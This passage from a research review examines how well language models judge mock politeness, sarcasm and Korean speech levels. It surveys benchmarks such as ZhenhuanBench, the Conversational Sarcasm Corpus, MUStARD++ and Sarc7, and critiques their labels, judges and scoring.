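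The reference labels are also open to question. The study does not describe who assigned them, and some are hard to follow. In one "mock polite" example, an actor is asked in an interview whether he would play an ugly character, and he laughs and says "Sure, sure". It is unclear who is attacking whom. A simulated example has the opposite problem, because a language model wrote it to be mock polite and it is far easier to recognise than the congratulation at court. In it, a guest arrives late at a barbecue restaurant, and a friend declares it a huge mark of respect that such a busy man has graced the place with his presence.

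### Turning commentary into questions

In October 2026, Kang, Gong and colleagues introduced a much larger test, ZhenhuanBench, in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*. They built it from the drama *Empresses in the Palace*. Their main source was 47 hours of online video in which one analyst explains the drama line by line. They transcribed the videos and matched the analyst's remarks to the screenplay. This gave them 1,506 lines, each with an interpretation.

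A language model then turned each interpretation into a structured record of the speaker's real intention, how far the feeling departed from the wording, which listeners understood, and which rhetorical device the speaker used. An audit flagged errors in 292 of the 1,506 records. In 136 of those, the model had written a plot summary instead of the speaker's intention, and in 61 it had invented details. The audit led to repairs in 269 records, but the number of errors it missed is unknown.

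From these records, Kang and colleagues made 1,592 test items of four types:

- **Intent:** choose the speaker's true intention from four options.
- **Listener's conclusion:** choose what a named listener privately concludes, again from four options.
- **Reactions:** describe in free text how each listener present reacts.
- **Politeness label:** choose between genuine politeness, mock politeness and overt impoliteness.

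A small model attempted each multiple-choice item from the options alone, and the items it could solve were rewritten or dropped. This and other automatic checks removed 81% of the candidate items. Each scene also ends before its consequences become visible, so that a later quarrel cannot reveal the answer.

### Labels, intentions and reactions

The public leaderboard uses 791 of the items and lists 33 existing models plus an 8-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues trained. The scores below are percentages.

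| Model | Intent | Listener's conclusion | Reactions | Politeness label | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.2 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.4 | 62.9 | 42.0 | 75.5 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
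| Qwen3-8B, before training | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 66.1 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 67.9 | 56.7 |

The two best models chose the right politeness label for 95 of 106 lines (95% confidence interval about 82% to 95%). This large improvement on GPT-5 suggests that the strongest models no longer mistake most mock politeness for sincere politeness, at least in this drama. Kang and colleagues report only accuracy for this task, so it is unclear how many of the 11 errors were hostile remarks mistaken for kind ones. They also used only lines for which the commentary supported a confident label, which probably excluded some of the most ambiguous ones.

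A model may well recognise the congratulation as a barb and still misjudge what it insinuates. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points lower on intent than on the label. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which is right a third of the time on the label task, which has three options, and a quarter of the time on the intent task, which has four. When the scores are rescaled as in kappa, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, GPT-6 Astra gets 0.84 for the label and 0.64 for intent. This comparison is rough because the two tasks use different sets of lines.

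For the reaction score, another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, compared each predicted reaction with the reference and gave 0 for a wrong one, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a match. A model would score 50% if all its predictions were partly right, so GPT-6 Astra's 58.4% doesn't mean that it predicted 58% of the reactions correctly.

Kang and colleagues checked this judge by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers. The two judges ranked the 34 entries almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.985 (1 means identical order). But rank correlation doesn't measure whether the judges gave similar scores. The models' scores also ranged from 13% to 58%, and such a wide spread makes consistent ranking easier.

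Sonnet mostly gave higher scores than Qwen. The gap was largest for Sonnet's own answers, which Qwen scored at 50.6% and Sonnet at 55.3%. Qwen's answers were among the few that Qwen scored higher than Sonnet did. Both differences are small, but they are what one would expect if each judge slightly favoured its own phrasing.

More importantly, both judges compared the answers with the same reference reactions. If the analyst misread a character, both would mark the right answer wrong and still agree. Judges can also make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise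 found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels. Neither study tested politeness, but their results make 0.985 weak evidence that the reaction scores are correct. Human scores for a sample of the answers would be better evidence, but Kang and colleagues report none.

### Whether a model understands the whole scene

Many of the lines come with several questions. For the congratulation, these might cover what the speaker intended, what the less astute consort concluded and whether the remark was mock polite. Kang and colleagues measured consistency as the share of lines for which a model answered every multiple-choice question correctly. They used the 156 lines with at least two such questions and reported results for seven models, not including GPT-6 Astra.

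The models differ much more in consistency than in accuracy. Kimi-K2.6 was 1.8 times as accurate as the untrained Qwen3-8B but 3.5 times as consistent. Much of this difference follows from arithmetic. If a model answers 65.5% of questions correctly, and its success on one question is independent of its success on the next, it will answer both of two questions correctly 0.655 × 0.655 = 42.9% of the time. That is exactly Kimi's consistency, and the other models' results are close to the same rule.

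| Model | Mean accuracy per line | Accuracy squared | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.5% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.7% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 53.2% | 28.3% | 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.2% | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 35.4% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.1% | 41.1% | 37.2% |

If a model either understood a scene or misunderstood it as a whole, its consistency would be close to its accuracy, which is about 65% for Kimi. Consistency is instead close to the square of accuracy, which suggests that a model that answers one question about a line correctly is not much more likely to answer the next one correctly. There may still be a modest link, because lines with three questions should pull consistency below the square. Anyone using a judge to explain remarks as well as label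 them should therefore check the explanations separately.

### New names for the characters

Viewers have written about *Empresses in the Palace* for years, so a model's training data may include the plot, or even an explanation of a particular line. To test this, Kang and colleagues replaced the names in 508 multiple-choice items with two sets of pseudonyms but left the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged.

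When the characters were renamed, Qwen3.8-Max's score fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 61.8% to 58.3%, which erased Qwen's clear lead. The original names seem to have helped the models draw on what they had already learned about the characters. The test may understate this effect, because a model that has memorised the dialogue can still recognise a scene under new names. Alternatively, the scores may have fallen because unfamiliar names made the scenes harder to follow.

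The study reports no results with the names changed for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it is unclear how much of their lead depends on familiarity with the story. A model labelling messages between strangers can't rely on such familiarity.

### What the commentary adds

Li and colleagues blamed missing context for their judge's failures with off-record criticism in feedback. One result from ZhenhuanBench appears to strongly support this kind of explanation. Gemma-4-31B correctly answered 65.7% of 216 questions from a separate, hidden set when its prompt contained the full scene, and 85.2% when the prompt also included a short excerpt from the analyst's commentary.

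| Prompt | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B, before training | Qwen3-8B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 62.0% | 44.0% | 52.8% |
| Full scene | 65.7% | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| Full scene and commentary | 85.2% | 60.6% | 75.5% |

But the excerpt contains the expert's interpretation of the line, including what the speaker implied and what the listeners understood, and the reference answers come from the same commentary. For the congratulation, the excerpt could state outright that the speaker is casting doubt on the child's father, and the model would only have to pick the matching option. The 19.5-point rise therefore shows mainly that Gemma can use an explanation when given one, and leaves open whether Gemma had lacked a fact or had failed to draw the inference from facts it already had.

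A researcher could separate these causes by adding only the background fact, that the Emperor has scarcely visited Fucha, and leaving the model to infer the insinuation. If accuracy rose nearly as much as it did with the commentary, the main problem would be missing information, whereas if accuracy hardly changed, the main problem would be the inference. Adding the full scene raised Gemma's accuracy by only 3.7 points, but this doesn't show which cause matters more, because the decisive fact may come from an earlier episode.

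The text of a line also lacks the speaker's tone of voice. Kang and colleagues gave three models the original audio of the line. Compared with text alone, the audio raised the accuracy of MiniCPM-o-2.6 by 3.1 points, did not change that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not help Qwen3-Omni. Perhaps the audio adds little because a courtier who wants to be able to deny an insult will keep her tone as polite as her words.

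Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, ran a cleaner test of context on real comments from Chinese social media, adding only the conversation itself and no expert's interpretation. Their 4,735 questions were about what an indirect or playful comment was doing in its thread, with five possible answers each. Eight models averaged 68.7% when they saw the preceding posts and 29.6% when they saw only the comment, against 20% for guessing. But the researchers had chosen comments that depend on context and removed questions that people could answer without it, so the drop would be smaller for an ordinary sample of comments.

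Even when given the thread, models sometimes interpreted hostile remarks as kind. Below a news story about a person with Down syndrome who became a lawyer, one commenter wrote that this was "the age of grand correctness" and that Kardashian would collapse on seeing the news. Hong and colleagues read this as a sneer at the achievement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, while writing a question about the comment, interpreted it as a tribute to the lawyer's ability. Hong and colleagues call this a common failure but do not count the cases.

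### Training a small model on the analyst's readings

Kang and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to Qwen3-8B. They converted 338 annotations into worked answers that cover the evidence, the mismatch, what each listener understood and the speaker's intention before giving the chosen option. Training on these raised the model's accuracy on the public multiple-choice questions from 36.8% to 52.3%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the annotations then raised it to 55.7%.

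Further rounds helped less and less. The researchers therefore looked for training questions that the model usually got wrong but could sometimes answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question and calculated how far the model beat guessing:

excess = share of correct samples − 1 / number of options

(They set negative values to 0.) The correction matters because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time, which makes almost every question look solvable. The model got extra training on the worked answers to questions with a clear excess. After repeated cycles, it reached 67.0%, matching the much larger Kimi-K2.6.

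The content of the annotations mattered. On the hidden questions, where the model had to pick the analyst's interpretation from several options, training on the worked answers added 25.5 points, while training on answers with shuffled content added only 2.8. But the model's score for describing reactions in its own words barely changed, from 26.9% to 27.4%.

It is also unclear how far the skill extends beyond this drama. The hidden questions come from different episodes but have the same characters and analyst. On six outside tests of sarcasm and implied meaning, the trained model beat the original by 0.6 to 6 points, compared with 30 points on the drama. Renaming the characters did not lower its accuracy, so it had not simply memorized which named characters hate which others.

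### One commentator and a court full of enemies

All 1,592 reference answers are based on one analyst's interpretation. Kang and colleagues looked for support in an English-language podcast about the drama and in the novel on which the drama is based. They found a supporting passage for 1,047 items, and for all but 24 of these it came from the podcast. This makes it less likely that the analyst's readings are idiosyncratic. But the podcasters are viewers too, and the researchers searched for supporting passages rather than asking them to interpret the lines independently. The novel includes the characters' private thoughts, so it is better evidence of what a speaker meant, but only 28 items cite it.

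Kang and colleagues report no human score on the questions, so 89.6% on the politeness label could be above or below what ordinary viewers achieve. Hong and colleagues did test people on their questions, and two people averaged 90.8% on a random sample of 300. On the 343 questions that annotators had revised, people scored only 64% and agreed with each other much less (kappa 0.53, down from 0.85). Some of the models' errors on those questions may be defensible readings. ZhenhuanBench probably contains such questions too, but they can't be identified without human answers.

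Fiction makes hostility unusually common and meaningful. Screenwriters plant veiled insults for viewers to discover, and in a palace drama about rival consorts, there is good reason to suspect a compliment. Most real congratulations are sincere. Suppose 20 of 1,000 congratulations in an office are barbed, and a judge catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the sincere ones. Of its 116 alarms, 98 would be false. A test made up of dialogue from palace dramas can show whether a judge detects polite insults, but a developer who wants to use the judge on office messages also needs to know how often it flags sincere ones.

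## Sarcasm as speakers mean it and as others perceive it

In one example, Steve spent half a year in Japan about two years ago. Ever since, whenever he eats with his friend John, he explains how people do things there, and John answers, "That's cool to hear!" On a scale from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic), the person who wrote John's answer rated it 1, while an observer who read the exchange rated it 6.

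In ZhenhuanBench, one analyst's reading decided what a line meant. In the cases here, the speaker and the observer disagree about whether a remark is sarcastic, so a judge can match only one of them. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) examines why these disagreements arise and whose answer language models tend to give.

### The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus

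The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus contains 7,036 replies, along with the situations that prompted them. To build it, Jang and Frassinelli (2024, *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*) asked 188 native English speakers to imagine being a close friend or colleague of someone named Steve and to type what they would say to him. In one situation, Steve smiles strangely and gives a watering can to a friend who owns no plants. One participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

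Participants rated the sarcasm of their replies only after they had responded to every situation, so being asked about sarcasm could not make their replies more sarcastic. Four to six other people then read each reply and rated it on the same scale. Speakers and observers also rated how annoyed the speaker was.

The speakers' ratings put 31% of the replies on the sarcastic side of the scale. The observers' average ratings put 34% there, though not necessarily the same replies. Both percentages are well above the 8–12% that earlier work reported, partly because the researchers deliberately made Steve silly or annoying in some of the situations.

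Steve was imaginary, and the replies to him were written, not spoken. The observers were bystanders reading a transcript, so the corpus can't show how the person addressed would have taken a remark. The speakers' ratings can also be puzzling. When Steve asks about the plan for a date that evening, one speaker replies, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this reply 6 for sarcasm, and an observer rated it 1. The speaker may have had a private joke in mind or picked the wrong end of the scale.

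### What observers go by

To measure how well sarcasm came across, Jang and Frassinelli gave each reply an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − (average gap between the speaker's rating and each observer's) / 6

The paper describes the average gap only as "normalized", but dividing it by 6 and subtracting the result from 1 reproduces the paper's examples. Suppose a speaker rates a reply 4. Observers who answer 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 1 are off by 5 points in total, which gives an alignment of 0.86. Observers who answer 5, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 3 are off by 7 points, which gives 0.81. Both groups average 3.83, so comparing averages would hide the difference. The largest possible gap is 5 points, so the score can't fall below 0.17. "That's cool to hear!", which its speaker rated 1, would get that score if every observer rated it 6.

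Jang and Frassinelli called a reply congruous if the speaker's own ratings of sarcasm and annoyance fell on the same side of the scale, and incongruous if they did not. John's answer is congruous because its writer reported neither annoyance nor sarcasm. The observer misjudged both, rating each at 6.

A regression over the corpus showed a similar pattern. Speakers and observers agreed more about sarcasm when the reply was congruous. They also agreed more about sarcasm when they agreed about the speaker's annoyance, but only if the reply was congruous (an interaction coefficient of 0.42).

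Part of this result is to be expected, because if speakers and observers both link sarcasm with annoyance, agreeing on one will usually mean agreeing on the other. But it also suggests that observers infer a good deal from the situation. Most people would be annoyed after two years of remarks about Japan, so a patient friend who means what he says can look sarcastic.

Jang, Braun and Frassinelli (2023), in *Intended and Perceived Sarcasm Between Close Friends*, found another difference between speakers and observers in the first 1,920 replies of the corpus, for which both groups also chose the intentions behind each reply from a list. Observers gave higher sarcasm ratings to replies they took for soft criticism, but speakers who said they had meant to criticise softly did not rate their own replies as significantly more sarcastic. Observers therefore seem readier than speakers to call hedged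 criticism sarcastic, and a judge trained or tested on observers' labels would inherit that tendency.

Jang and colleagues recount that outside annotators in Oprea and Magdy's work missed 30% of the tweets that their writers had meant as sarcastic, and that 45% of the tweets the annotators did call sarcastic were not meant that way. Scored like an LLM judge, the annotators would have a recall of 70%, a precision of 55% and an F1 of 0.62 for the sarcastic class. A model with an F1 of 0.62 against the tweet writers' own labels would look mediocre, but it would match the human annotators.

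### Whose labels the models match

Jang and Frassinelli compared two kinds of language model on the corpus. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, small models that can classify text but are not built to write it. The researchers fine-tuned them by training them further on labelled replies from the corpus. The Llama and Qwen models are generative, like the models used as LLM judges, and received only a zero-shot prompt. The researchers converted all ratings to yes or no at the midpoint of 3.5 and kept equal numbers of sarcastic and non-sarcastic replies.

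The table gives F-scores against each set of labels.

| Model | Congruous: speaker | Congruous: observers | Incongruous: speaker | Incongruous: observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
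| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

All six models did worse on incongruous replies. On congruous ones, the encoders matched the observers better, while all four generative models matched the speakers better. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that generative models take the speaker's perspective by default.

There are reasons to doubt that explanation. The researchers defined congruity from the speaker's ratings alone. In a congruous reply, the speaker's sarcasm label matches the speaker's annoyance label, so a model that detected only how annoying Steve was would often predict the sarcasm label correctly. This shortcut fails on incongruous replies, where the generative models' closer agreement with speakers' labels almost disappears.

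The encoders also differ from the generative models in both model type and training. An average of several observers' ratings is steadier and easier for a model to learn in training than one person's rating of their own joke. Jang and Frassinelli (2024) got an F-score of 0.73 when they trained and tested BERT on observers' labels, and 0.68 when they used speakers' labels for both. The generative models had no such training. Fine-tuning a generative model on each set of labels would show whether the difference comes from the model or from the training.

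Qwen2.5 7B's macro-F1 of 0.36 is barely above the 0.33 that a program would get on two equally common classes by giving every reply the same label.

The generative models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models that researchers would now choose as judges. Jang and Frassinelli recommend repeating the work with larger models. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reused the corpus in a competition on annotator disagreement (see below), but predicting the distribution of ratings is a different task from choosing between a speaker's view and an observer's.

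### Asking for an observer's view

Jang and Frassinelli suspected that their prompt had steered the models towards the speaker's perspective, since it asked whether John's response was sarcastic. They wrote another version that introduced a third person, Sarah, who analyses conversations between Steve and John. This prompt asked the model whether Sarah would say 1 or 0. They tried it on the two 3-billion-parameter models, and it did not improve the results. The eight F-scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the original prompt. A version without Sarah's name gave similar results.

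The models' answers focused on what John felt and was trying to express. Jang and Frassinelli interpret this as a sign that the models keep to the speaker's perspective even when told to take an observer's. But, as they acknowledge, a human observer also has to work out what John meant. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, predicted that Sarah would say 0 because John was "offering a sympathetic ear", a reason an observer could easily give too.

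The prompts also differed in format. The original told the model to respond with only 1 or 0, while the Sarah version allowed it to explain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the perspective from the effect of the explanation. Sarah is also a single imaginary reader, whereas the reference label averages the ratings of several real ones. A fairer prompt would tell the model how the researchers made the label.

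Jang and Frassinelli also tried adding the speaker's annoyance rating to the prompt. Qwen2.5 3B's scores against speakers' labels rose by 0.12 on congruous replies and 0.14 on incongruous ones. The other models showed no consistent benefit, and on incongruous replies Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by 0.07 and Qwen2.5 7B's by 0.05. These losses make sense if the models treat annoyance as evidence of sarcasm, because in an incongruous reply that would lead them to the wrong label.

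### When observers disagree with one another

Jang and Frassinelli split the replies at the average level of disagreement among the observers and scored the models on each group. All the models did better on the replies where the observers agreed more.

| Model and reference | Little disagreement | Much disagreement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, observers' labels | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| BERT, speakers' labels | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
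| A larger generative model, observers' labels | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| A larger generative model, speakers' labels | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The paper concludes that disagreement lowers the generative models' scores more against observers' labels than against speakers', but lowers encoders' scores equally against both. The figures don't support this contrast, because the drop is larger against observers' labels for both BERT (by 0.08) and the generative model (by 0.06).

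A simpler explanation for both models is that the reference label averages the answers of observers who disagree. Six observers answered 5, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 3 for one reply. Their average of 3.83 makes the reference label "sarcastic", although three of the six answered below the midpoint. If the person who answered 5 had answered 2, the average would be 3.33 and the label would flip. A judge that calls this reply sincere is marked wrong even though half of the observers agree with it.

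Averaging can't explain the drop against speakers' labels, because each label comes from one person. Replies that observers disagree about are probably ambiguous to models too.

### Television dialogue read as text

The replies in the corpus were originally written, so readers missed nothing by seeing only text. That isn't always true of television dialogue. The best-known English dataset of sarcasm in such dialogue, MUStARD, has 690 scenes from shows such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, half of them sarcastic. In one scene, the words alone convey the sarcasm when a man asks whether anyone can tell that he is perspiring and hears in reply, "No. The dark crescent-shaped patterns under your arms conceal it nicely." In other scenes, the sarcasm depends on a voice, a face or something that happened earlier in the series.

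Two annotators labelled each MUStARD video, and a third settled their disagreements. According to Jang and Frassinelli, the first two agreed with a kappa of only 0.23 on most of the videos and 0.59 on the rest. If each of them labelled half the videos in the larger group sarcastic, a kappa of 0.23 means that they agreed on about 62% of that group, even with picture and sound.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three models on MUStARD++, an extension of MUStARD with about 1,200 clips. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 67.5%, compared with 63.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 61.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models received text, with instructions and examples, but no audio or video. Some of the reference labels depend on facial expressions and gestures, so some of the models' errors may involve sarcasm that doesn't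 appear in a transcript.

GPT-4o's average recall over the two classes was 67.1%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34 on a balanced dataset. From the text alone, it agreed with the final labels somewhat better than MUStARD's annotators agreed with each other on most videos. This comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, because a settled label is usually easier to match than another individual's. The datasets also differ, since MUStARD++ contains additional clips.

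The errors still matter to anyone who trains on the labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small sarcasm detector on the text and sound in MUStARD++. It reached an F1 of 70.8% with human labels and 61.8% with GPT-4o's labels. The F1 rose to 67.4% when people resolved the cases on which the language models disagreed.

They used this last procedure to build PodSarc, a dataset of 11,024 podcast segments. GPT-4o and Llama 3 labelled the transcripts separately and disagreed on 2,884. Two doctoral students in phonetics reviewed those, paying particular attention to the voice, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58. Nobody reviewed the other 8,140 labels, which make up 74% of the dataset. If a speaker used sincere words in a sarcastic voice, both models could label the transcript "not sarcastic", and no reviewer would listen to the segment.

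### What a model makes of the voice

Some newer models accept sound and pictures directly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same MUStARD++ clips with different inputs. Its macro-F1 was 53.9% with the transcript alone, 61.8% with transcript and sound, and 62.2% with transcript, sound and video frames. The frames added little, but they were still images, which don't capture movements such as an eye-roll.

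Sound mostly helped the model find sarcasm that it had missed. In the 181 test clips, adding sound corrected 23 misses and 1 false alarm, but caused 11 new false alarms and 2 new misses.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, found the same trade-off between errors in the larger Qwen3-Omni. When they added sound to the English transcripts, missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 percentage points and false alarms rose by 9.8, both as shares of all clips, which implies that accuracy fell by about 2 points. F1 for the sarcastic class still rose by 2.7 points because it doesn't count correctly recognised sincere remarks, so reporting F1 alone would make the added sound look like an improvement.

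Sarcastic lines in MUStARD++ tend to be louder, lower in pitch and longer than sincere ones, but the sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm had a raised pitch and irregular pauses, as a stereotype of expressive speech might. To test whether these features caused the errors, Chen and colleagues altered only the pitch and pauses of other sincere clips. The models then classified up to 60% of them as sarcastic. The same alterations also caused errors in Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge with access to the voice therefore has more of the evidence behind the reference label, but may still use it badly.

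### Seven kinds of sarcasm

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) classifies sarcasm by type instead of only marking whether it is present. Four annotators sorted the sarcastic lines of MUStARD into seven types. They accepted a label when at least three of them agreed and discussed the rest. A fifth annotator then labelled all the lines independently and agreed with the consensus at a kappa of 0.67.

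The table shows how often the fifth annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the consensus. Claude had two prompts, one with instructions to reason step by step and the other with instructions to identify the emotions of the context and the remark before giving the label.

| Type | Definition | Fifth annotator | Claude, step by step | Claude, emotions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | Passive-aggressive frustration behind politeness | 39% | 6% | 9% |
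| Deadpan | Flat, emotionless delivery | 55% | 33% | 50% |
| Polite | Insincere compliments or excessive courtesy | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Obnoxious | Rude or provocative remarks aimed at others | 67% | 25% | 39% |
| Raging | Exaggerated anger | 71% | 25% | 42% |
| Manic | Erratic, excessive enthusiasm | 75% | 20% | 20% |
| Self-deprecating | Mockery of oneself | 87% | 26% | 35% |
| Not sarcastic | | 95% | 91% | 66% |

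Brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm were the hardest for the fifth annotator. Brooding and polite sarcasm both use polite wording for a hostile purpose, like the mock politeness of the previous section, and their definitions overlap. The researchers' example of brooding sarcasm, "Sure, I'd love to stay late again", also fits the description of polite sarcasm as "insincere" and "overly courteous". Deadpan sarcasm is defined partly by tone of voice, and the models had only text.

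Over all eight classes, including "not sarcastic", the fifth annotator's macro-F1 was 0.67. The models scored much lower, even with the best of four prompts for each: Gemini 2.5 reached 0.37, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.35, GPT-4o 0.33, Llama 4 Maverick 0.28 and Qwen 2.5 0.21. All of these models have since been superseded. The kappa of 0.67 overstates agreement on the types of sarcasm, because many of the lines were sincere and the fifth annotator recognised nearly all of those.

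Claude achieved the best accuracy in the study, 57.1%, with step-by-step reasoning, but answering "not sarcastic" every time would score about 50%. Asking Claude about emotions first raised its macro-F1 from 0.25 to 0.35, but it then labelled a third of the sincere lines sarcastic.

All the models made the same mistake on a scene from *The Big Bang Theory*. Howard tells Raj that his wife has taken a dog for a walk. Raj, who doesn't believe it, asks whether they went down "Liars' Lane", then explains: "A lane frequented by liars. Like you, you big liar!" The consensus label for the explanation is "not sarcastic", presumably because Raj now states the accusation openly. The models labelled it obnoxious sarcasm, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their missing the playful tone. But the line completes a sarcastic joke, and a viewer who labelled the exchange as a whole might well choose the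 same label as the models.

### Two listeners and a viewer

*ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) presents a sarcasm detector that uses only sound. Two people with experience of analysing speech listened to the audio, without pictures, of the 50 television clips for which the detector's predictions were least certain. One called 33 of the clips sarcastic and the other 27. They agreed on 34 of the 50 (kappa 0.34).

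The low figure applies to these 50 clips, not to spoken sarcasm in general. The researchers chose clips that were difficult for the detector, and the low agreement suggests that many were difficult for listeners too.

A third person watched the full video and marked sarcasm in all 50 clips, including 12 that both listeners had called not sarcastic. For those 12, this person noted cues such as pursed lips, sidelong glances and an airline agent's polite smile. Singh and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of the clips need visual evidence, which would limit any detector that works from sound alone.

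The design can't establish that limit. The listeners had to decide whether each clip was sarcastic, but the viewer had to mark where the sarcasm began, peaked and ended. Someone told to do that will tend to find sarcasm in every clip. In the notes, the viewer also drew on knowledge of the characters, such as Sheldon's usual manner, which isn't visible in a short clip. Singh and colleagues could have first asked the viewer for a yes or no, or had another person answer the listeners' question with the picture on.

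### What a wrong label can mean

If a judge labels "That's cool to hear!" sarcastic when the speaker meant it sincerely, the label is wrong by the speaker's account but agrees with the observer's. A researcher who has both sets of labels can count how many of the judge's errors the observers share. When most observers make the same mistake, the speaker's meaning probably did not come across, and a more capable judge might make it too. The judge's own weaknesses are easier to see when the observers' labels match the speaker's and the judge's does not.

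When the reference is an average of observers' ratings, the individual ratings matter for interpreting a model's errors. If all six people rated a reply 5 or 6, a model that disagrees has clearly misread it. If they split three to three, whether the model is counted as wrong depends mostly on the researcher's choice of cutoff.

When labels are made from video, it matters what the judge could see and hear. In the German dataset *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025), people labelled the transcript, the sound and the picture separately, so researchers can compare a model with people who had the same evidence. People did best from sound, and models from text. If people reading the transcript also miss the sarcasm, the remedy is to give the judge the recording, though the false alarms in Chen and colleagues' study show that this can create new errors.

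A scheme like Sarc7's, which divides sarcasm into seven types, penalizes small and large mistakes equally. A judge that labels brooding sarcasm as polite sarcasm has still detected the hostility, but it loses as much credit as one that misses the hostility and answers "not sarcastic". Merging the seven types and rescoring the answers as sarcastic or not would distinguish these two errors.

Most labels in PodSarc are judgments that GPT-4o and Llama 3 agreed on when given a transcript. If a newer judge, using the podcast's audio, detected sarcasm that both had missed, its correct answer would count as an error.

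## Languages other than English and mixed-language text

Apart from the Chinese dialogues and the palace drama, most of the studies so far tested judges in English. In another language, a judge's labels can differ from human ones for at least three reasons:

- **Poor reading:** the model misses words or endings that a native speaker would notice.
- **Different conventions:** the model understands the words but misjudges how polite or ironic they are in that language.
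- **Unstable labels:** the annotators disagree so much that even a perfect judge could not match them closely.

A better model may fix poor comprehension, but making a label more stable requires more annotators per item. We can sometimes use the studies below to distinguish poor comprehension from unstable labels, but none cleanly isolates a difference in conventions.

### Speech levels in Korean

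Korean speakers mark politeness with sentence endings. Traditional grammar has six speech levels. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the three most common ones in replies from an in-car voice assistant.

| Level | Typical use | Typical endings |
|---|---|---|
| *Hapsyo* | Strangers, formal reports, high respect | *-da*, *-kka*, *-o* |
| *Haeyo* | Everyday polite talk, often among equals | *-yo* |
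| *Hae* | Close friends and family | *-hae*, *-a*, *-eo* |

English has no equivalent endings, so translating Korean remarks into English before giving them to a judge removes much of this evidence.

Japanese has a comparable system, *keigo*, with forms that express respect for superiors and outsiders and humility about oneself. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) notes that speakers who use these forms incorrectly can seem rude. A judge therefore needs to recognise which form is used and know which one the relationship calls for.

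The Korean test covers only the form. Three annotators and eight models judged whether each reply kept to its assigned level, and the models matched the human labels 69% of the time on average. Jeong and colleagues then added a simple program that rejects a reply if any sentence has an ending from the wrong level, and average agreement rose to 94%.

| Level | Replies | Agreement among annotators (kappa) | Models alone | Models with the check |
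|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | 101 | 0.95 | 81% | 91% |
| *Haeyo* | 96 | 0.80 | 71% | 93% |
| *Hapsyo* | 54 | 0.65 | 56% | 97% |

The models did worst on *hapsyo*, where the annotators also agreed least. The errors came from the models rather than from unstable labels, because the models matched 97% of the same labels once a program had checked the endings. The majority label must therefore mostly follow a rule that is visible in the text, and the annotators' disagreements may have been slips of attention.

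Some models seem to have barely applied the distinction. A judge that accepted every reply would score 39%, because only 21 of the 54 *hapsyo* replies kept to that level. Claude 3 Haiku and two Korean models, HCX-DASH-002 and Kanana 1.5, scored exactly 39%, so specialising in Korean evidently did not prevent the error.

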